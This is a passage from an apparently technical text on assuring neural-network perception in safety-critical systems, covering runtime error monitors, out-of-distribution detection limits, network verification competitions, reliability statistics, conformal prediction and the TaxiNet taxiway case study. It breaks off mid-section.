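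Longer records can reveal a change in the whole stream of data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes 800 test cases in which the inputs to text classifiers changed. An alarm eventually sounded in all 800, but only 694 counted as valid detections, because the others had an alarm before the change or in a matching stream without a change. The slowest combination of classifier and change took an average of 94 steps to detect, which would be more than nine seconds if each step were one drone image.

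Checking a stream repeatedly also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) presents a test designed to limit the probability of a false alarm however long the monitoring lasts. In its image experiment, the signal is the entropy of the softmax scores, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. For two labels, the entropy is 0.13 when the scores are 0.97 and 0.03, and 0.69 when they are equal.

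### What an alarm means when errors are rare

Suppose 1% of a classifier's outputs are wrong, and its monitor flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. For 100,000 outputs, the counts are as follows.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct outputs | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 alarms (about 15%) are true, and 100 of the 94,150 accepted outputs (about 0.11%) are wrong. The monitor therefore reduces the error rate of the outputs the supervisor uses by a factor of more than nine, even though most of its alarms are false.

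In general, if a share *e* of outputs is wrong and the monitor flags a share *c* of wrong outputs and *f* of correct ones, the share of alarms that are true is

*ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

If only 0.1% of outputs were wrong, 1.8% of alarms would be true. If mist raised the share of wrong outputs to 20% and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, 82% of alarms would be true, but 2.6% of accepted outputs would be wrong. To judge how seriously to take an alarm, an operator therefore needs to know how often the classifier is wrong under current conditions, as well as the monitor's test results.

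### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many published monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the network's training data, because a network should do well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones. This is only partly true, since the drone's classifier may find a child in unfamiliar fog but miss one in a grey coat on a clear summer day.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they catch wrong outputs. They add that there is no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. As they brightened a set of test images in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and 38%. Any cutoff for calling the images unfamiliar would be arbitrary, but the classifier's label for each image is either right or wrong.

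Guérin and colleagues ran experiments with three standard image collections and two network designs. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images, making 54 scenarios across the two designs. Three of the sets contained new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which have small changes designed to cause errors. They then used the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

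Even this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half of the 18 scenarios with new objects. It missed a larger share when the images were altered or adversarial, and it rejected many correct outputs.

The share of errors the perfect detector misses depends on the mix of images. Suppose a test has 10,000 familiar images, of which the classifier gets 7% wrong, and 10,000 unfamiliar images of new objects, which it cannot label correctly. The perfect detector catches 10,000 of the 10,700 errors, or 93%. But if only one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the classifier makes about 71 errors per 1,000 images and the perfect detector catches one of them. A drone that mostly sees ordinary gardens could be closer to the second case.

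Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing monitors across the 54 scenarios. A box monitor called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors by a clear margin, but it had no clear lead at detecting unfamiliar inputs. An engineer who compared monitors only on how well they detect unfamiliar inputs might therefore choose the wrong one. The researchers also slightly improved a simple box monitor by excluding training images that the classifier had misclassified. The average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that were true stayed at about 68%.

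*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the same methods for a different reason. Confidence-based methods treat an input as unfamiliar when the model is uncertain about it, and feature-based methods do so when its features are far from those of the training data. But an ordinary image can be hard to classify, and an unfamiliar one can have features close to those of the training data. Larger models and more data did not solve this problem. It matters less to a supervisor than to someone trying to find unfamiliar inputs, because an uncertain label calls for caution whatever the cause, though a confident label on an unfamiliar image remains dangerous.

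### When unfamiliar inputs are detectable in principle

A detector of unfamiliar inputs normally has to learn from familiar examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is possible. The paper defines the task as learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of training examples grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. It proves that the task is not learnable if every combination is allowed, except in trivial cases where there is no real choice of detector.

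The difficulty comes from images that could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose half of the familiar images and half of the unfamiliar ones show the same plain white surface. If 10% of images in use are unfamiliar, the detector should accept white surfaces, but if 90% are unfamiliar, it should reject them. The training examples are the same in both situations, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

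Fang and colleagues proved that the task can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap. This second result has three conditions:

- The available detectors have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that they can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.
- For every input, at least one available detector rejects it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept.

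Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet the first condition. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the task remains impossible if the detectors are unrestricted, even if the number of examples needed may vary with the data.

They also found conditions that make the task learnable, such as a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar data. Suppose images have one feature, ranging from 0 to 1, and unfamiliar images always differ from familiar ones by more than 0.1. The detector can accept everything within 0.1 of a training example and reject everything else. It then never accepts an unfamiliar image, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as it gets more examples. Ten intervals of width 0.1 cover the whole range, and one example in an interval makes the detector accept the whole interval. With 1,000 examples,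 the detector should therefore reject at most about 0.4% of familiar images on average. With six features, there are a million cells, and the same bound requires 100 million examples.

Another sufficient condition is that familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap and the probability density of one of them varies smoothly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties of this kind. The impossibility results mean that no detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar input, but they don't show that a detector will fail on a particular camera.

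Experiments have likewise found no universal method. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared monitors using AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random unfamiliar image a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. A score of 50% is no better than chance. On a network that reads handwritten digits, a monitor called GradNorm had the best score for noisy images, 89%, but scored 0% on images with inverted colours. A Mahalanobis monitor scored 66% on the noisy images and 100% on the inverted ones.

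### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer networks and larger datasets have not solved the problem. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 3.1 million images, reports no consistent advantage for newer network designs over the older ResNet. It describes the false-positive rates as too high for many real uses.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports the FPR@95 of 21 detectors. To compute this measure, researchers set a detector's threshold so that one of two mistakes, accepting an unfamiliar image or rejecting a familiar one, occurs 5% of the time, and then report the rate of the other. The lowest rate for any combination of detector and network was 64.4%. Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance were the best, or within 2.3 percentage points of the best, for every network. The rate also depends on the quality of the test images. Cleaning 11 other test sets reduced the average rate from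 22.6% to 12.2%.

A detector that does well on photographs may not work on other data. *MOOD* (2026) covers 264 test settings for networks that predict the properties of materials, and concludes that existing detectors largely do not transfer to this field.

Results for detecting wrong outputs are more encouraging. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that an image's features can change in ways that barely affect softmax confidence. Their monitor, CANARY, adds a measure of how typical these otherwise ignored features are for the predicted label. They chose all its settings using familiar data. Under shifted conditions, CANARY matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests, with the largest gains on naturally occurring shifts. Because that total includes ties, it mainly shows that the extra signal rarely makes detection worse. The gains were smaller where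 confidence already worked well.

### Choosing a threshold before the threat is known

Measures such as AUROC average over all thresholds, but a monitor has to use a single threshold, and engineers usually choose it before they know which threats the machine will meet. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much this lack of knowledge matters. They used 24 combinations of monitor, network and image dataset, and tested each against nine threats, one at a time. The threats were again new objects, altered images and adversarial attacks.

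For each threat, the researchers chose thresholds using four sets of images: familiar images alone, familiar images with that threat, familiar images with the other eight threats, and all of these together. They then tested the thresholds on separate familiar images and examples of that threat.

Dang and colleagues first chose the threshold that maximised F1, which combines the share of errors caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are true (precision). In 116 of 864 experiments, the monitor then rejected every test image. This can happen when errors are common in the images used for tuning. If 80% of outputs are wrong, rejecting everything gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. They therefore tried balancing the data before computing F1. They also tried the g-mean, √(recall × specificity), where specificity is the share of correct outputs that the monitor accepts.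 If the monitor rejects everything, specificity is 0, so the g-mean is also 0.

Thresholds worked best when the tuning images included the threat the monitor would later face. When that threat was unknown, tuning on familiar images alone with the g-mean worked better than adding images of other threats. Dang and colleagues examined an example in which the other threats spread the monitor's scores so widely that the threshold ended up too high or too low. They leave open whether a narrower set of related threats would help.

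Published results may therefore be too optimistic if researchers tuned and tested their monitors on the same threat. For the drone, images of mist would help engineers choose a threshold for mist, but adding a random mix of blurred, noisy and adversarial images could make that threshold worse.

### Remaining hazard and lost availability

A monitor with a higher detection score does not necessarily make the machine safer, even when the score measures how well it detects wrong outputs. Suppose the drone can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of correct outputs. At that limit, monitor A catches 50% of errors and monitor B catches 80%. A would catch every error at a 20% false-alarm rate, while B would have to reject every image to do so. If straight lines connect these points on each monitor's ROC curve, A has an AUROC of 0.925 and B has 0.875, but at the 5% limit A misses two and a half times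 as many errors as B.

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that depend on what happens to the machine. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost because of the monitor. In the simplest version, every wrong output is equally dangerous, and each measure is a share of all outputs. The base-rate example then has a safety gain of 0.9%, a residual hazard of 0.1% and an availability cost of 4.95%. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same measures to a monitor made of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true.

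In a more realistic test, engineers score the consequences of each output, as Guerin and colleagues did in a driving simulator where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or detected objects appeared too suddenly. It caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors, counted frame by frame, and raised a false alarm on only 6.5% of frames.

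The results for the whole car were much worse. Without the monitor, accidents occurred in 15% of the 53 simulations, and the monitor prevented only half of them. It also reduced the car's driving time by 80%, because the car stopped at the first alarm and did not start again. The simulated car could stop instantly, so a real car would probably avoid fewer accidents.

The monitor for emergency drone landings rejected about 80% of unsafe landing areas, but it reduced the hazard of the final landing choice by only about a third. If the monitor rejects a safe area, the drone may have no good alternative, and it then opens a parachute wherever it is. An alarm makes the machine safer only if the fallback is safer than acting on the learned component's output. Ferreira and colleagues note that a safer fallback is hard to provide when every other way of controlling the machine also relies on learned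 perception.

Dario and colleagues used the simpler version to test monitors for a detector that locates runways during landing. An operating-conditions monitor used position and attitude data to check whether the aircraft was within the approved approach path. An unfamiliar-input monitor used the four image properties described earlier, and a box monitor checked features inside the network. The table gives results for 2,212 synthetic images. The last column is the residual hazard divided by the share of images accepted.

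| Monitor | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Box monitor | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, but much of this came from rejecting 41% of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced the hazard to 12.0%. The detector was still wrong on almost 18% of the images that the supervisor accepted, partly because Dario and colleagues required the predicted box to match the runway closely. Some of the lost availability may be justified, because an aircraft outside the approved approach path should not use the detector even when it is right.

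The results changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The unfamiliar-input monitor rejected every image, which removed the hazard, while the box monitor caught only 6% of the errors. In the thickest fog, the detector was right on 71% of images, but the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected almost all of them. Under moderate frosted blur, the unfamiliar-input monitor caught only about 15% of errors.

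Dario and colleagues therefore recommend using one kind of monitor to remove clearly unfamiliar images and then the other to check the rest for signs of error. They still consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

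## What samples can and cannot establish about a statistical model

A monitor reduces the number of wrong labels that the supervisor acts on, but some always get through. Engineers would not have this problem if they could prove the drone's classifier correct, as AJPF proved properties of rule programs. The usual argument that they cannot has three premises of unequal strength: nobody has formally defined "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, whether a label is right depends on the world outside the program, and training does not derive the learned function from requirements.

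### Defining a pedestrian in pixels

To prove a classifier correct, an engineer needs a formula that separates images containing a pedestrian from all others. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian as a head, a torso, arms and legs, but the engineer would then need pixel definitions of "head" and "leg", which are no easier to write. Definitions in ordinary language can also leave cases out. The dictionary definition discussed in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), "a person going on foot", would exclude somebody in a wheelchair, so the specification would have to use "person" instead.

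The white paper acknowledges that any definition outside mathematics is ambiguous in this way. The difficulty therefore comes from the task, so a hand-coded pedestrian detector would be just as hard to verify.

*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes labelled training images as an implicit specification, but adds that it is not mathematically precise. A network could agree with every labelled image and still be wrong about a new one.

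*CAMUS* (2019) offers a better reply by including a simulator in the property. The engineer places the pedestrian in the simulator, so the pedestrian's position is a known number and doesn't have to be recovered from pixels. If *g* is the program that turns settings *s* into an image, the property could be "for every *s* that puts a person on the pad, the classifier labels *g*(*s*) 'occupied'". This property is exact, but it covers only images that the simulator can produce. A proof also needs a mathematical description of *g*, which *CAMUS* leaves to later work.

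Engineers can also specify part of what they want. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a logic for requirements on a detector's outputs, and cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software kept changing its classification of her. A rule that an object must not keep changing class would have exposed this fault without defining "pedestrian", but it would not catch a detector that consistently mislabelled her, for example as a plastic bag.

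### Labels and the world

Suppose a life-size cardboard photograph of a child is on the pad, and the drone's camera produces exactly the image that a real child would have produced. The label "a child is on the pad" would be true for the real child but false for the photograph. No function of the image can be right in both cases, so no property of the network alone can be equivalent to the label being true.

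Proofs about rules also depend on assumptions about the world, so the contrast with statistical models is one of degree, though a very large one. The braking proof assumed a deceleration *b*, and that assumption was false on a wet road. But *b* is a single number that engineers can measure beforehand and a monitor can check during braking. Nobody has a comparably short list of quantities that determines whether an image of a garden contains a person.

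*VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing systems with learned parts, avoids having to specify those parts separately by applying the specification to the whole system. For example, "the car never hits anything" is easy to check in a simulator, and a wrong label from a learned part matters only if it leads to a collision. The results still depend on how closely the simulator resembles the road.

### A function that nobody derived from requirements

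In conventional assurance, engineers show that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that any code that doesn't serve a requirement is harmless. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts this with training, where developers adjust weights until the model answers the examples correctly and hope it will also answer similar ones correctly.

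The fact that a network was not derived from requirements is a weak objection to proving properties of it, because a proof concerns what a function does, not how it was produced. Researchers have proved properties of a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and returns a turn advisory, so a property can refer directly to those numbers. The lack of a derivation matters more when engineers estimate, before testing, how likely a component is to contain faults.

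### What neural-network verification proves

When a network's input is an image, researchers most often prove local robustness. They take one labelled image *x*₀ and a small number ε, and prove that the network gives the same label to every image *x* whose pixels each differ from those of *x*₀ by at most ε. There are too many such images to test individually, so the tools calculate with ranges of values.

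Suppose a tiny network receives a brightness change *x* between −1 and 1. It computes *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and its score for "occupied" exceeds its score for "clear" by 1.5 − *a* − *b*. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so the difference is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, it does not rule out a change of label, so a verification tool splits the range at zero. If *x* ≤ 0, then *a* = 0, and if *x* ≥ 0, then *b* = 0. The difference is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the label stays "occupied" across the whole range. The best tools combine such splitting with tighter bounds and run on graphics processors.

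An annual competition tests which problems these methods can solve. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition covered 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The table gives some of its results.

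| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Photo classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGGNet-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

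Some of the aircraft problems originally took days or never finished, and three tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since one tool proved every property of the largest network but only three-fifths of those for transformers about a two-thousandth of its size. The largest network used in 2026 comes from a 2022 benchmark. Verification of object detectors is still at an early stage. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of a detector, but the designers had replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one, and its images were only 52 by 52 pixels.

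Verifiers are also programs and can be wrong. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so these problems are unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The second-placed tool, which an AI coding agent mostly wrote over two months, gave no incorrect answers in the main track. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

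### Stability and accuracy

A classifier that labelled every image "clear" would pass every robustness test, because nothing could change its answer, but it would miss every child. Bloomfield and Rushby make the general point that safety engineers ultimately want accurate perception, not robustness.

Accuracy and proven stability can differ, even in networks trained to be easy to verify. Researchers tested one such network on 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, allowing each pixel to change by 2 brightness levels out of 255. The network labelled 83.5% of the photographs correctly. For 66.0%, the label was correct and α,β-CROWN proved that it was stable. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verified share fell to 60.3%, partly because more proof attempts timed out. When the researchers trained a network to withstand changes of 8 levels, its accuracy was only 57.2%. The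 traffic-sign classifiers correctly labelled between 82% and 96% of German test images, but no tool proved any property of them.

Even the 66.0% covers only images close to test photographs that people had already labelled. During a landing, the drone could run the same check on a new image to prove that a tiny brightness change would not alter the label "clear". A child stepping onto the pad changes many pixels by far more than 2 levels, so the proof does not cover that case. If the network has already missed the child, the proof shows only that it would still miss the child after a tiny brightness change.

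The competition also includes problems close to the *CAMUS* idea. In one, a trained image generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and draws a car at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. The eight proofs establish accuracy, not just stability, but they rely on a learned generator to define what "a car 20 metres away" looks like, and nobody has proved that its images match what a real camera would record.

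### How long failure-free testing would take

If engineers cannot prove that a component is accurate, they can run it and count failures. Suppose it runs for *n* hours without one and they know nothing else about it. One way to express this ignorance is to treat every failure probability per hour, from 0 to 1, as equally likely beforehand. The chance of surviving *n* hours is then 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of surviving 2*n* hours is 1/(2*n* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of another *n* hours without failure:

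(*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1) ≈ 1/2

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this result to airliners, for which a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion hours. To support that rate, testers would need about a billion failure-free hours, or around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. The problem predates today's neural networks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements of one failure in a billion hours prompted the paper they submitted on the subject in 1990.

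To be 95% confident that a component's failure probability is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a component failing at rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p* for small *p*. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a self-driving car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it does better. *Certified Control* (2021) cites a similar figure of 275 million miles.

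Samples can establish that a model meets a modest reliability target. To show that the drone's classifier misses no more than one person in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 images of people with no misses, or about 47,000 with a single miss. The images must be independent, so ten images of the same child taken within a second do not count as ten trials. They must also be representative of the images the classifier receives in use. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that this is demanding even for a target of one failure in a thousand, because testers must sample real operation accurately and judge every result correctly.

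A monitor's results are especially hard to judge. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that once a monitor intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If the drone aborts a landing, analysts have to reconstruct how the landing would have gone. They also show that logs that don't distinguish misses from false alarms when recording failures can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

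### What prior confidence adds

Airliners do get certified, because engineers know more about their software than that it passed some tests. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, express this knowledge as a probability *p* that the software has no faults at all. If it does have faults, let *q* be its chance of failing in any one hour. The chance of surviving *n* hours is then

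*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink however long the software runs. After *n* hours without failure, the chance of another 10*n* is

[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)¹¹ⁿ] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

Because *q* is unknown, conservative Bayesian inference uses the value that gives the highest probability of failure in the next 10*n* hours. This value lies between the extremes, because a large *q* would probably have caused a failure during the test and a tiny one would probably not cause a failure in the next 10*n* hours. For *p* = 0.95, it is about 0.24/*n*.

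| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Worst-case chance of another 10*n* hours without failure |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 85.0% |
| 50% | 59.6% |
| 0% | No guarantee |

With the earlier assumption of complete ignorance, the chance would be only about 9%. This is what Bloomfield and Rushby mean when they say that 95% prior confidence stretches *n* hours of evidence to about 10*n*. Most of the confidence in the table comes from the prior. Testing raises it only from 95% to 96.4%, and for a period of 100*n* hours the worst case is 95.3%.

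Certification can proceed in stages. An aircraft type may fly a billion hours in its lifetime but only 100,000 in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin. If the first year is safe, it provides evidence to support more flying in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early passengers bear more risk, but argue that this risk is already tolerable. The method also requires the future to resemble the past, which is doubtful for a network that its makers keep retraining.

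For aircraft software, the 95% figure comes from examining requirements, specifications and code. The standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical level. Rushby and colleagues proposed an experiment in which certifiers would estimate how many of 100 systems that met a group of objectives would ever fail because of the faults those objectives address. This was only a proposal, so even for conventional software the 95% figure is an assumption that seems to fit experience.

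No inspector can trace a learned component's weights to a specification, and its test results usually refute the claim that it has no faults. For example, a classifier that is right on 99% of test images has already failed on 1% of them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) accepts that AI systems fail in operation and allows a weaker starting point, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. This is easier to defend, but it leaves out the possibility that the system has no faults, on which the long predictions depended.

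These calculations also assume that test results are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that when an assessor doubts this, conservative confidence rises as failure-free tests accumulate, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. It falls because even a good component with a small, steady failure rate should eventually fail. If it never does, the tests may be repeating one another, as they would if a drone filmed the same empty pad a million times, and a long run of successes then reveals little about the failure rate. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) even found cases in which a few failures would have justified more confidence than none.

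### Conformal prediction

An engineer can accept a weaker guarantee than a very low failure rate. Conformal prediction can bound any model's error with a chosen probability. For example, it could bound how much a car's learned detector overstates the gap to an obstacle, which is the dangerous kind of error.

1. Collect 99 readings that played no part in training and for which the true gap is known.
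2. For each one, subtract the true gap from the estimate.
3. Sort the 99 errors from lowest to highest.
4. For 95% coverage, take the error in position (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Suppose it is 3 m.
5. In use, allow for an overstatement of 3 m in every reading.

The next reading's error and the 99 others make 100 errors. If the readings are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any rank. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case it is at most 3 m. This holds regardless of how the detector works or how its errors are distributed.

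With *n* calibration readings and a permitted error rate α, the bound is the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the errors are sorted in ascending order. That position exists only if *n* is at least 1/α − 1. As with testing, a lower permitted error rate therefore requires more readings. A 95% bound needs at least 19, a 99.99% bound needs at least 9,999, and a bound that fails once in a billion readings needs about a billion.

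For the braking car, a 3 m allowance raised the required gap from 54.35 m to 57.35 m. But if the 3 m is a 95% bound, about 50 of every 1,000 readings may overstate the gap by more than 3 m. At one reading every half second, 1,000 readings take a little over eight minutes of driving. Most of the 50 errors would be harmless because no obstacle would be near the limit. However, the safety proof holds only if every reading stays within the bound. If errors were independent, the chance of 1,000 good readings in a row would be about 5 in 10²³. To have a 95% chance that all 1,000 stay within the bound, an engineer could lower α from 0.05 to 0.00005. This takes at least 19,999 calibration readings, and the bound would almost certainly be much larger than 3 m.

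The 95% is also an average over all conditions. If 90% of readings come from daylight, a bound that holds for 99% of daylight readings and only 59% of night readings still has 95% coverage overall. Bounds that vary with the situation can reduce this problem, and Zheng and colleagues suggest writing them into the contract between perception and the rules. Similarly, if the detector missed 4% of pedestrians and reported an empty road, those readings would fall within the permitted 5%, and the bound for the rest could still be 3 m.

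The verification tools NNV and n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, use conformal techniques on networks too large for their exact methods. The guarantees are then only probabilistic, as the NNV team acknowledges in its competition entry.

### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails if the car calibrates its detector in dry weather and then drives into fog. If fog doubles every error, the readings off by more than 3 m are those that would have been off by more than 1.5 m in dry weather, so their share might rise from 5% to 30%. This change can't be detected from the calibration data, which would be the same if fog had no effect. Any guarantee that still holds when conditions change therefore needs an assumption about how the new conditions relate to the old ones.

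If engineers know what will change, they can reweight the data. Suppose fog accounts for 1% of calibration readings and 30% of readings in use. They can weight each foggy reading by 30 and each clear one by about 0.7. The adjusted bound is valid if fog affects the detector as it did during calibration. But in a sample of 1,000 readings, the ten foggy ones would carry 30% of the weight. If the sample had no foggy readings, there would be nothing to reweight.

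Test evidence similarly loses value when the setting changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much of it an assessor may carry over for an autonomous vehicle. In its example, 9% of scenarios in the new setting are adverse, compared with 14% in the old one, yet 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one.

Adaptive conformal inference needs no description of the change. After each reading, the system finds out whether the error exceeded the bound. It then adjusts the permitted error rate:

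αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.05 − *m*ₜ)

Here *m*ₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the permitted rate adjusts. With γ = 0.01 and a starting rate of 0.05, each error above the bound lowers the permitted rate by 0.0095, which widens the bound. If fog made every reading exceed its bound, the rate would fall below zero after six readings, and the system would then have to treat every gap as unknown. Six readings take three seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 60 m.

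With these settings, the method guarantees that the share of excesses over *T* readings differs from 5% by at most 96/*T*. Over 1,000 readings, the share could be as high as 14.6%, and the excesses could all occur at the start of the fog. The system also needs the true gap soon after each estimate. A car may be able to get it by measuring again as it moves closer, but the drone cannot detect that its last "clear" was wrong, so it cannot apply the correction.

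Separate detectors can raise an alarm when the data change, but they also have a delay, during which the supervisor relies on a bound that no longer holds. In the slowest text-classifier trials, the delay averaged 94 steps. At two readings a second, that would be 47 seconds, or 940 m of travel at 20 m/s.

A proof can cover a change in the inputs before it occurs if engineers can model the change. One benchmark in the 2026 competition joins a classifier of handwritten digits to a generator that slants them, and tools try to prove that every slanted version within a range keeps its correct label. Six tools solved all 72 problems, proving the property in 64 and finding counterexamples in 8. A similar proof about snow for the drone would need a generator that could draw every way snow might cover a garden, a pad and a child.

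## Calculating the failure probability of the whole system

A system can fail less often than its learned component makes errors, because a single error may not cause a failure. If a network misjudges an aircraft's position on a taxiway once, the aircraft may drift a little before the next image corrects the mistake. Three misjudgements in a row near the edge could put the aircraft on the grass. To calculate how often that would happen, engineers have to combine the network's error rates with the rules that act on its output and the way the aircraft moves.

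Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a violation is, not only whether one is possible. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied the method to TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway.

### Replacing the camera and the network with a table

TaxiNet takes a colour image from a camera on the aircraft and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. The network has 24 layers, and nobody can describe mathematically every image the camera might record. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced both the camera and the network in their model with a table of how often TaxiNet is right.

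The estimates were first sorted into categories. An aircraft within 1.6 metres of the centreline is in the centre, one between 1.6 and 4.8 metres away is left or right, and one between 4.8 and 8 metres away is far left or far right. Beyond 8 metres, it has left the taxiway, which counts as a failure. There are three headings: left, straight (within about 12 degrees of the centreline) and right. An angle of more than 35 degrees also counts as a failure, because the aircraft would be hard to steer back.

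Boeing supplied 11,108 images for which the true position and heading were known. Counting how often TaxiNet assigned each true category to each estimated one produces a confusion matrix. Dividing each count by its row total gives these probabilities for position:

| True position | Images | Read as far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 0.254 | 0.364 | 0.382 | 0 | 0 |
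| Left | 2,693 | 0.004 | 0.368 | 0.627 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Centre | 4,084 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.842 | 0.148 | 0 |
| Right | 3,304 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.339 | 0.658 | 0.002 |
| Far right | 629 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.404 | 0.356 |

In the model, an aircraft that is far left gets the reading "centre" with probability 0.382, regardless of the image. The size of the table depends only on the number of categories, so the method works equally well whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion.

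TaxiNet is most accurate when the plane is in the centre, which Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute to training images taken mostly while the plane followed the line. A similar table for heading shows that TaxiNet recognises a left heading 95.7% of the time, a straight one 67.5% and a right one 51.6%.

### Adding the rules and the movement

The controller uses only the estimated categories:

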